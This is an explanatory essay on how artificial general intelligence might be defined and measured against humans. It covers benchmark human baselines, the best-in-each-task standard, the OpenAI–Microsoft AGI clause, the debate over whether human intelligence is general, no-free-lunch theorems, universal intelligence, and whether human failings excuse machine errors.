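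An average also doesn't show that a system matches the experts in each subject. A system that scored 100% on half the questions and 79.6% on the other half would average 89.8%, though it would be well below expert level in many subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) documents mistakes in the test, including questions with missing context and others with wrong answer keys. If 3% of the keys were wrong, a person who knew every answer would score about 97%. Even a perfect score on exam questions wouldn't show that a system could treat a patient.

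Once someone has published an estimate like this, others reuse it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used scores from published tests to place groups of humans on the same capability scale as AI models. It lists 89.8% as the "domain expert" score on MMLU, with a note that the figure is an estimate, alongside scores from experts who took other tests. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) contains another composite, for a harder version of an existing test that combines text and images. The test's designers estimated a human score from the answers that 90 experts had given on the original test, without asking anyone to take the new one. They assumed that those experts would do about as well when the question appeared inside the image.

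The Policy Lab's scale also has "committees", which combine people in different ways. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the committee score is 35%, the share of problems solved by at least one team from a group of about forty strong undergraduates and experts. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the score is a majority vote of five crowd workers. These methods can give very different scores. If three people each get 60% of questions right independently, their majority vote is right 65% of the time, but at least one of them is right 94% of the time.

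Composite scores can mislead when different groups take different tests. When the Policy Lab's researchers included all 38 benchmarks, average humans scored as more capable than domain experts, because the average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but used to be hard for AI models, while the experts had mostly taken difficult scientific ones. The researchers removed eight benchmarks to get a sensible order, and they warn that most of their human groups have only two to four scores each.

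*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers who use a human baseline to describe how they recruited the participants, how much time and what resources the participants had, and how uncertain the result is. It also asks developers who call the baseline "expert" to name the field of expertise. Such reporting would help, but even a well-reported composite can't show how many people match the system on every task. Researchers could count them if every adult in the sample that Burnell and colleagues propose did all of the tasks.

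### A machine whose weakest skill is human-level

The main objection to the best-in-each-task standard is that it measures something other than human-level general intelligence. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) explains that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every skill, the first machine to qualify will in practice be much better than humans at many of them. Its other skills may keep improving while its weakest one catches up.

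To see how large the effect could be, suppose that people who do a job for a living score 100 at it on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose also that the machine gains 10 points a year in every skill.

| Skill | Surgeon | Machine now | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 60 | 120 | 140 | 150 |
| Programming | 40 | 110 | 130 | 140 |
| Contract law | 55 | 95 | 115 | 125 |
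| Reading X-rays | 90 | 85 | 105 | 115 |
| Negotiation | 95 | 70 | 90 | 100 |

After two years, the machine is better than the average professional at four of the five skills, but it still falls short of the standard because of negotiation. It meets the standard after three years, when it translates better than all but about one in 2,300 professional translators. It would be misleading to call it "human-level" at that point, or to say that its mediocre negotiating meant it lacked general intelligence a year earlier. Nobody doubts that the surgeon has general intelligence, even though she is below the professional average at all five skills.

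The size of the overshoot depends on the assumption that all the skills improve together. If the developers raised only the three weak skills, each to 100, the machine would qualify with 120 in translation and 110 in programming, which are good but unremarkable scores for professionals. Even then, no human would equal it, because it would have the breadth of five different specialists.

AI Impacts considers a looser meaning, on which a human-level machine can compete with a human overall, with some superhuman talents and some missing skills. It finds this hard to define usefully, because a company may already be willing to pay more for a microscope than for a worker, but a microscope has no general intelligence. AI Impacts therefore keeps the stricter meaning, but warns that predictions about human-level machines may come true before any machine technically qualifies. In the example, translators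 and programmers would feel the effects at least three years before then.

### Whether a definition has to fit its clearest examples

A defender of the best-in-each-task standard could reply that people may choose whichever definition suits their purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed this idea in 1950 under the name "explication", which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. He thought a good replacement should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other three requirements allow. It doesn't have to match the old concept in every case. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which once covered whales, with a narrower one that proved much more useful.

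Carnap's approach allows a definition of AGI to differ from ordinary usage, but it doesn't obviously allow one that excludes humans. When zoologists redefined "fish", they excluded whales, which were an outlying example, but kept trout and herring. Humans are the central example of general intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues call them the only existing one. A definition that excludes humans keeps hardly any similarity to the original concept, so it would need to be extremely fruitful to make up for that.

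The philosopher P. F. Strawson had a more general objection to explication. He thought that an exact replacement for an ordinary concept doesn't help someone puzzled by that concept, much as a physiology textbook doesn't help someone who wishes he understood the human heart. Knowing that a machine can't yet outperform every professional doesn't tell people whether it has the kind of intelligence they have.

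A definition of artificial general intelligence has to fit humans even though they aren't artificial, because "artificial" describes only where the intelligence comes from. If an exact copy of the surgeon's mind ran on a computer, it would be strange to say that the copy lacked general intelligence while she had it. The exception is if "AGI" is purely the name of an engineering target. In that case, a new name such as "high-level machine intelligence" or "replacement AI" avoids the problem, because neither implies that a human should qualify.

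### Four purposes

A definition of general intelligence meant to help us understand minds has to include people, because they provide most of the evidence about how general intelligence works, develops and fails. A researcher who adopted the best-in-each-task standard would have no examples to study. Price is also irrelevant for this purpose. AI Impacts mentions a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year, which would change nothing for ordinary workers but would teach researchers a great deal about intelligence.

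For forecasting automation, the right comparison is with the person who does the job now, and cost matters as much as skill. The best-in-each-task standard works best for this purpose, but "every task" is still too strict. AI Impacts points out that if a few customers insist on human waiters, machines won't have replaced every waiter, but this will hardly matter. It also imagines machines that replace all hairdressers by giving slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price, which shows that machines can take over a job without ever doing it better than people. A forecaster would therefore do better to ask what share of the work machines can do at a given quality and price than to ask when they will be able to do all of it.

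A contract needs a trigger that both sides can check. The most prominent AGI clause, which no longer exists, was in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. It would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows it from 2019. OpenAI's public definition, about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, was too vague to settle a dispute. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement instead tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to check but have little to do with intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology like the iPhone can also make billions.

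In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement in which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention the AGI clause, but Willison concludes that it is no longer in force, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares "AGI Era" With Astra Launch* reports that Brockman ended a briefing in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". By then, Microsoft's rights no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

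Amazon's investment in OpenAI had a similar trigger. GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon would have to buy its remaining shares within five business days of an undisclosed milestone, which other press reports described as AGI. That trigger no longer matters much either, since Amazon had completed the full $50 billion investment by the end of July 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. The best-in-each-task standard would be even harder to apply in a contract than OpenAI's public definition, because the two companies would have to agree on a test for every occupation. Microsoft and OpenAI settled on calendar dates, which need no interpretation.

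Developers and governments use risk thresholds to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards, and waiting for human-level performance in every task would be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues define "pandemic AI" by the single ability to engineer and produce pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and "cyberwarfare AI" by the ability to carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. A system could have either ability and still be unable to hear a wrong note or remember last week. Legg argues in the Google DeepMind interview that one can't understand the risks of a system that is superhuman in some areas and fragile in others by placing it on a single scale. A risk threshold needs to compare the system with a highly capable human, but only in the dangerous task. In the invented example, a threshold set at the level of the average professional programmer would apply to the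 machine today, three years before it met the standard for all five skills.

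## Whether human intelligence is general at all

The standards considered so far compare machines with people, and the case against the strictest one assumes that people have general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues deny this, arguing that humans are specialists who mistake their own range of abilities for generality. Yann LeCun, one of the paper's coauthors and a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in late 2025.

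### Two ways of being general

Goldfeder and colleagues think people confuse two ideas when they call humans general. One is that an average educated person can do many different things, such as planning a journey, threading a needle and reasoning about abstract ideas. The other is that humans as a species can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess.

They argue that both ideas are circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then hold up humans as the model of it. Against the first, they point out that the average person can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. Against the second, they argue that humans adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered for survival and poorly to others. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, and who therefore shows roughly how far a human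 can adapt to chess. The best programs beat him easily, and writing one that can is no longer very difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it.

The example shows that human learning has a ceiling in chess. But generality depends on the range of tasks someone can do, and Carlsen can also drive to a tournament, give an interview in English and learn a new card game, none of which a chess program can do.

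Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than people. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. They can't echolocate as well as bats, but they have learned something that human brains presumably didn't evolve to do.

LeCun argues that human intelligence seems general only because there are many problems we can't imagine. Fast Company (2025) quotes him as saying that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine". But people can describe plenty of problems that they are hopeless at, such as multiplying two fifty-digit numbers in their heads. Any problems that nobody can imagine would count only against the claim that human intelligence is universal, which is much stronger than the claim that it is general.

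### Objections to other definitions

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, a definition of the goal of AI research should be feasible and consistent, and it should let researchers measure their progress. They think the well-known definitions of AGI all fail on at least one count:

- **Not feasible.** Legg and Hutter's definition covers every computable environment, and no system with finite resources could do well in all of them.
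- **Not consistent.** Definitions based on human abilities call a limited range of tasks "general". This is their complaint about Hendrycks and colleagues, about Hassabis, and about the AI researcher François Chollet, who admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.
- **Not assessable.** OpenAI's definition would require an ever-growing set of tests to cover "most economically valuable work".

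The complaint about consistency depends on reading "general" as "universal", and the word doesn't usually mean that. A general practitioner, for example, treats a wide range of illnesses but refers other patients to specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this sort of reply and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think of humans as general may aim only to imitate them. That is a good reason not to make human abilities the target, but it doesn't show that humans lack general intelligence.

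Their replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They don't expect one system to master everything at once, and would rather have separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. Still, their definition uses the all-tasks standard's wording, "any task humans can do", but applies it to learning and requires superhuman performance.

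Some researchers define general intelligence as the ability to learn useful tasks and measure it by the speed of learning. But if one system learns languages faster than another and mathematics more slowly, neither is faster overall until someone decides how much each subject counts. The definition also doesn't specify which tasks are useful, so someone still has to choose them, although the system now has to learn the tasks instead of already being able to do them.

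### Generality relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Angshul Majumdar argues that generality can't be defined without choosing tasks. He treats it as a relation between an agent and a family of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time and other resources. Generality depends on the distribution because an agent that does one task well and another badly, like the surgeon who can operate but can't read a musical score, passes if only the first task comes up and fails if only the second does.

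Another of Majumdar's results bears directly on the all-tasks standard. Suppose there are *m* tasks, and an agent's score on task *j* is Πⱼ. Its expected score under a distribution μ is the average of these scores, weighted by how often each task comes up. Then

lowest expected score under any μ = lowest of Π₁, …, Πₘ.

Requiring an agent to do well on average however the tasks are distributed is the same as requiring it to do well on every task. Its average can't be lower than its lowest score, and the two are equal when its worst task is the only one that comes up. Anyone who defines general intelligence by performance but rejects the all-tasks standard therefore has to say, at least roughly, which tasks matter and how much.

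Majumdar also states that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy an agent's generality, but his proof shows less. If a definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, the proof requires moving more than 5% of the weight onto tasks the agent fails. An agent already close to the limit could lose its generality after a smaller change, but one that rarely failed would still count as general.

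He concludes that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning without a distribution. This is too strict for many comparisons. A car's fuel efficiency also depends on where people drive it, but a car that uses less fuel than another on almost every road is more efficient for almost every purpose. Similarly, the surgeon does better than Deep Blue at almost everything except chess, so she is more general unless chess makes up most of the tasks.

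### Hassabis and LeCun on finite brains

Hassabis answered LeCun's podcast remarks on social media in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he says a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because its architecture is like a Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Hassabis thinks human brains and large AI models are both approximate Turing machines. He also finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, let alone science and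 the Boeing 747.

LeCun and his co-authors reply that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if brains are approximate Turing machines, which they consider far from obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

People can do far more in theory than in practice. Someone with a pencil, unlimited paper and the instructions of a chess program could work through them by hand and find the same moves. But at one step per second, they would need more than thirty years to do what a computer running a billion steps per second does in one second. Being able to follow any program is also different from being able to learn anything. A laptop is close to a Turing machine too, and it doesn't learn anything until someone installs a program that does. Hassabis may be right that brains are extremely general,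 but their resemblance to Turing machines isn't enough to make them so.

However, being able to learn only a tiny sliver of possible problems doesn't show that humans are more specialised than some other possible mind, because every finite learner has this limit. A panel of 300 switches, for example, has 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a task consists of giving the correct answer, yes or no, for each setting, most such tasks have no pattern that would shorten the list of answers. People could learn almost none of them, and neither could any machine that anyone will ever build. Few people would want to memorise a patternless list anyway.

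The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He argues that a brain can perform any computation if it has enough time and memory, and that people can add both with paper and computers. A person could therefore understand anything an alien could, though perhaps much more slowly. Deutsch holds that this ability to create new explanations without limit doesn't come in degrees.

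If Deutsch is right, the surgeon could in principle understand any piece of music or mathematics. But she might understand a task without being able to do it. She could spend a week working out why a chess program chose a certain move, for example, and still be unable to find such moves during a game. Deutsch's argument also assumes that people can find the right explanation, but a brain that could run any program might never come up with the one it needs.

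### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues rely on a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, to argue that a truly general system is impossible. The theorem has several versions. One version, which *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) presents as a special case of a theorem by David Wolpert, is about learning from examples:

Let *X* be a finite set of inputs and *Y* a set of *k* possible outputs, and suppose that every function from *X* to *Y* is equally likely to be the true one. A learner sees the correct outputs for some inputs and predicts the rest. Then every learner's expected error rate on those predictions is (*k* − 1)/*k*.

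This is the error rate of random guessing. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version of the result by counting. If there are *n* inputs and the learner has seen *m* of them, then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, these functions divide equally among the *k* possible outputs. The examples therefore give no reason to prefer one prediction to another.

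A light that is either red or green each day illustrates this. Two learners see its colour on Monday and Tuesday and predict its colour on Wednesday. One always predicts that Wednesday's colour will match Tuesday's, and the other always predicts that it will differ. The last column of the table gives the probability of each sequence if the light has a 90% chance of keeping its colour from one day to the next.

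| Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | "Same" is right | "Change" is right | Probability if the light rarely changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red, red | Yes | No | 40.5% |
| Red, red, green | No | Yes | 4.5% |
| Red, green, red | No | Yes | 0.5% |
| Red, green, green | Yes | No | 4.5% |
| Green, red, red | Yes | No | 4.5% |
| Green, red, green | No | Yes | 0.5% |
| Green, green, red | No | Yes | 4.5% |
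| Green, green, green | Yes | No | 40.5% |

Each learner is right in four of the eight sequences, so if all eight are equally likely, neither does better than a coin flip. If the light changes only 10% of the time, the learner that predicts "same" is right 90% of the time, and the one that predicts "change" is right 10%. The first learner does better only because its assumption fits how the light behaves.

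A similar theorem applies to methods that search for the best option. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that if all possible landscapes were equally likely, someone looking for the lowest point would on average do as well by climbing as by descending. According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, a finite set of equally likely problems gives this result if and only if it includes every problem made by shuffling the values of any problem in the set. Shuffling the heights on a map of Switzerland would put low-lying points next to alpine summits at random, so no set of realistic landscapes meets this condition. Igel and Toussaint conclude that sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet it either.

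A learner's average performance over all possible problems does little to predict how well it will do in a structured world, because in almost all of those problems the past is no guide to the future. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years but is just as likely to be green tomorrow. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it absurd to assume that all problems are equally likely in real situations, because the world is massively structured. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that real problems share much of their structure, and that the built-in tendencies of neural networks suit that structure well.

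Wolpert treats the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the world. But he warns that saying the world has structure isn't enough to justify any particular learner. In a world where the light usually changed colour, "change" would be the better rule. Someone also has to argue that the learner's assumptions match the world's actual structure.

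Evolution can't provide those assumptions from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to every situation it could face. Those that respond correctly on the first three days survive. If every possible set of responses was equally common at the start, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day. Selection produces creatures that cope with new situations only if some patterns of response are already more common than others in the starting population. This may well be the case in biology, since simple molecular machinery computes some functions much more easily than others.

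The theorem therefore supports the claim that human learning has a bias, which Hassabis accepts, but it doesn't show that the bias is narrow. Expecting familiar causes to have familiar effects is useful in surgery, cooking and chess, even though that expectation fails in most of the worlds mathematicians can define. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it had to divide it among infinitely many. But a system doesn't have to learn each task separately. Someone who learns to read, for example, can use that skill in thousands of jobs.

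### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter deal with the problem of averaging by giving simple environments more weight. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn this into a formula, which *A clarification of misconceptions, myths and desired status of artificial intelligence* (2020) reproduces:

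Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum taken over all environments μ in E.

- π is the agent, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is one environment, such as a game, a maze or a job, and E is the set of all computable environments with suitably limited rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
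- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total of its results.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent can therefore do badly in most environments and still get a high score, as long as it does well in the simple ones.

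Goldfeder and colleagues call this definition infeasible, but its formula sets no passing score. It gives every agent a score, including agents that fail at almost everything, so it is an all-tasks standard only if someone requires the maximum score.

The score can't be calculated exactly because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for "musical score", environments that involve reading music would have short descriptions and therefore more weight, which would lower the surgeon's score. No language is obviously correct, so the choice of language plays much the same role as Majumdar's distribution.

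People might not score well even in a neutral language. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that humans would be "pretty hopeless" at predicting a randomly chosen complicated program, and would rank low on this type of scale. A commenter replies that nothing with limited computing power could predict such programs, and points out that people have learned to specialise in thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, before evolution could produce any animal specialised for them. Humans could score low against an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and still be far more general than any other known animal.

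### Generality by degrees

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, defends this comparative view. Deep Blue could play only chess. The methods behind AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, also worked for chess and Atari video games, so they were more general, though they couldn't handle everyday errands such as buying milk. Humans are more general still. They dive deeper than whales and fly faster than falcons in machines they designed, although their distant ancestors rarely built anything more complicated than a spear. The page acknowledges that nobody has a mature theory for putting numbers on such comparisons.

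In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to measure generality separately from capability. They plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, and its generality depends on how the successes are distributed across difficulty levels. Suppose two people each attempt ten tasks at each of ten difficulty levels. The first solves every task up to level five and none above it. The second solves half of the tasks at every level. Both solve fifty tasks, so they are equally capable, but the first is more general because she solves all the easy tasks. The tasks she solves have an average difficulty of 3, compared with 5.5 for the second person. For a given capability, a lower average means greater generality.

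Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that some highly capable agents were very specialised.

The result depends on how one measures difficulty, though. If a task's difficulty is the amount of computation it takes, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is easy and recognising a friend across a street is hard. People fail many tasks that are easy by this measure and succeed at many hard ones, so they look specialised, much as LeCun says. If a task's difficulty is the share of people who fail it, people look far more general, because most people succeed at the easy tasks by definition. So LeCun and Hassabis could agree on everything people can and can't do and still disagree about how general people are.

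### Learning instead of performing

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking account of what the learner already knew, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise. If a Norwegian learns Danish in six months and a Korean learns it equally well in a year, the Korean may be the more efficient learner, because she started with much less relevant knowledge. A program that becomes excellent at chess after playing millions of games has great skill but may have little intelligence by this measure.

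Chollet agrees with LeCun that human learning has a bias. His example is that people are very good at drawing a short route through a set of points, but do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point when asked for the longest route. The two problems are stated in almost the same way, but only the short-route problem resembles everyday navigation.

*Universal Intelligence* argues that the speed of learning matters as well as its result. Someone who can do a difficult task immediately may just have experience of it, and someone who can do it eventually may just be persistent, since trying a vast number of possible solutions will sometimes work. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. They also warn that tests of what someone can do now may underrate a good learner who had little education. On this view,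 the surgeon's inability to read music is not evidence about her intelligence, because she has never tried to learn.

### Whether everyone could learn everything

Nobody has time to learn every task that humans can do. A weaker standard is that a person could learn any single task that someone else can do if she gave up everything else. People with amusia fail this standard on hearing wrong notes, and people with face blindness may fail it on recognising faces. Whether everyone else meets it depends on how much practice can achieve.

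Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, combined 88 studies, with more than 11,000 participants in total, that measured how much structured practice people had done and how well they performed. Differences in practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games such as chess, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions. Across all the studies, the figure was 12%, later corrected to 14%.

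The 26% share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so a chess player's hours of practice predict her performance about as well as one cognitive ability predicts another. The remaining 74% includes measurement error and differences in starting age and quality of teaching, as well as any effect of talent. The share also depends on who is compared, and the studies mostly compare people who had all practised to some extent. Hours of study would explain very little of the variation in how well adults who grew up in Budapest speak Hungarian, but exposure to the language would explain nearly all of the variation among adults worldwide.

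The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who developed the idea of deliberate practice, thought that Macnamara and her colleagues had defined it too broadly by including activities that no teacher had designed for the individual learner. When he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed the data in 2019 using a stricter definition, practice explained 29% of the variance, and 61% after correcting for measurement error.

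In the same year, Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated Ericsson's best-known study, which had compared three groups of violinists. They found that the least accomplished group had practised for about 6,000 hours by the age of twenty, while the good and the best violinists had each practised for about 11,000. This suggests that practice matters a great deal for becoming good, but that becoming one of the best also depends on something else.

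Chess provides more direct evidence because players have ratings. Gobet and Campitelli (2007) studied 104 players in Argentina. One had become a master after about 3,000 hours of practice, while another had needed more than 23,000. Others had practised even longer without becoming masters. They might have succeeded with better coaching or an earlier start, but at that rate a person could spend her working life on one skill and still fall short.

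Whether people meet a standard based on what they can learn depends on the level of skill it requires. Most people could probably learn to play a sensible game of chess, read a simple tune or hold a conversation in Hungarian, but very few could learn to play chess like Carlsen. If the standard requires ordinary competence in one new task at a time, most healthy adults come close but don't quite meet it, because of conditions such as amusia. If it requires them to match the best performer in any task they choose, nearly everyone fails, as they do when the standard covers only what they can already do.

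### Expertise as stored patterns

The skills people learn may be narrower than they look. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) argues that experts rely mostly on a large store of patterns from their own field. He is answering David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who think that real intelligence does "more with less" by applying a few general ideas to many problems, as physicists do when they use the same inverse-square law for gravity and electric charge. Kilov thinks this standard is so high that most human thinking would fail to meet it.

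Much of his evidence is about how badly people transfer what they know to new problems. In a 1980 experiment, Gick and Holyoak had people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then asked them how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 participants found it without a hint that the story was relevant. In another version, everyone who was told to use the story succeeded.

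Experts have similar trouble with unfamiliar tasks. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart patients, and radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones. Surgical skill is also specific to particular procedures, so it may be a collection of separate abilities rather than a single one. In one study, surgeons' years of practice didn't predict how well they did on a simulator for keyhole surgery, and only previous experience with that simulator did.

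Kilov thinks we should keep calling human expertise intelligent and apply the same rule to machines, rather than conclude that people lack general intelligence. A system of millions of specialised modules with no general principles to unite them, which he calls an "archipelago of experts", would then also have general intelligence.

His evidence fits Goldfeder and colleagues' picture of humans as specialists, but it mostly concerns skills people already have rather than their ability to acquire new ones. A neurologist who can't diagnose heart disease could retrain as a cardiologist, and a bridge player eventually gets used to new rules. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that the closest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module", which produces specialised skills but isn't good at anything else by itself.

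If general intelligence includes the ability to learn new tasks, a fixed set of expert modules isn't enough. Suppose a system has a million such modules and someone invents a new board game. Unless the system can learn the game, an engineer has to add another module. A surgeon could learn the rules in an evening, though she would probably play badly at first.

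## Whether human gaps excuse machine gaps

Kilov applies the same rule to the skills of people and machines, and defenders of AI systems often apply a similar rule to failures. When a chatbot gets a simple sum wrong or summarises a book that doesn't exist, they reply that people also get sums wrong and misremember books. They use this parity argument to claim that a machine's failures don't count against its general intelligence, because humans also fail at some tasks.

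The argument against the all-tasks standard partly supports excusing machine gaps, since failing at one task doesn't prove that a person or a machine lacks general intelligence. But a failure can still be evidence of that lack. For example, a surgeon who couldn't follow a conversation would alarm her colleagues, though nobody would be surprised that she can't read music.

### Inflated pictures of human performance

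Critics of AI sometimes compare it with people more capable than any real person. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this habit "anthropofabulation". It combines two mistakes, defining an ability by the way humans happen to have it and exaggerating how well humans perform. He borrows the idea from debates about animal minds. Some researchers compared children tested on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees tested with strangers behind Plexiglas, so the scores reflected the conditions as well as the species.

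One of Buckner's examples is the complaint that neural networks need millions of labelled pictures, while a child can learn what a toy looks like from a single encounter. He thinks we should count views rather than encounters. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images per second, so ten minutes with a toy provides 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, and the brain replays some of them during sleep. Nobody knows exactly which views should count as training examples, but the child clearly gets more than one, and Buckner estimates tens of thousands.

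Counting properly doesn't always close the gap between human and machine practice. AlphaGo played more than 100 million games of Go against versions of itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. To match AlphaGo's total, he would have had to replay every game in his head about 2,000 times.

Buckner also discusses meaningless patterns that image-recognition networks label as ordinary objects. Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns with a list of labels, and people were good at guessing which label the network had chosen. The networks also had to pick from a list, whereas a person can normally say that a picture shows nothing in particular, so some of the strangeness of the networks' labels came from the test itself.

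Buckner establishes that critics should test people under the same conditions before they blame a machine for failing, though the results may favour either side. He doesn't claim that these replies show that neural networks think as people do. He also sets aside several harder questions, such as whether networks can transfer what they learn to very different tasks or distinguish causes from correlations.

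### Strange intelligence

Machines make some errors that no human would make, even on a fair test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that even these errors don't necessarily show a lack of general intelligence. They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to have "strange" intelligence. Such an intelligence may be superhuman in one domain and worse than human in another, or combine real insight with silly mistakes in the same domain.

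Like Legg and Hutter, they understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environments, but they think any single score for it would be arbitrary. They argue that if intelligence were a single scale, one absurd mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, would place a system far below people. They think such a mistake reveals only a blind spot. Humans have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a creature that didn't experience them.

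The comparison with illusions works for isolated errors. Someone who misjudges the length of two lines can check them with a ruler, and the mistake rarely affects anything else she does. A blind spot matters much more if the system can't notice it, or if it causes failures on many tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, since they only rule out conclusions from a failure on one task or a small range of tasks. They also warn enthusiasts that a high IQ test score, which may go with many other abilities in people, doesn't show that a machine has those abilities.

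### The common-floor objection

According to the common-floor objection to the parity argument, people differ mostly in skills that take special training, while machines have failed at tasks almost anyone can do, such as remembering a conversation the next day. A surgeon's inability to read music therefore doesn't excuse a machine's failure at these basic tasks.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell gives an example of a school maths problem with an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that several models did much worse on school maths problems when such details were included. Mitchell thinks these failures set AI apart from people, in whom one skill often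 predicts similar skills. She adds that exams written for humans depend on this. A bar exam can predict how well a candidate will do as a lawyer partly because human candidates haven't memorised large parts of the internet.

However, if a machine's success at one task is weak evidence about its other abilities, then so is its failure. A model that miscounts kiwis could still be excellent at contract law. Mitchell's observation therefore supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel as well as the critics.

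A rule from probability theory shows where the two sides disagree:

odds after a failure = odds before × P(failure | general intelligence) / P(failure | no general intelligence)

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a system has general intelligence, and that systems without it fail almost any task 99% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of adults can't read music and 1% can't remember a conversation the next day. If generally intelligent machines fail each task as often as people do, a failure to read music lowers your estimate only to 45%, but a failure to remember the conversation lowers it to 1%.

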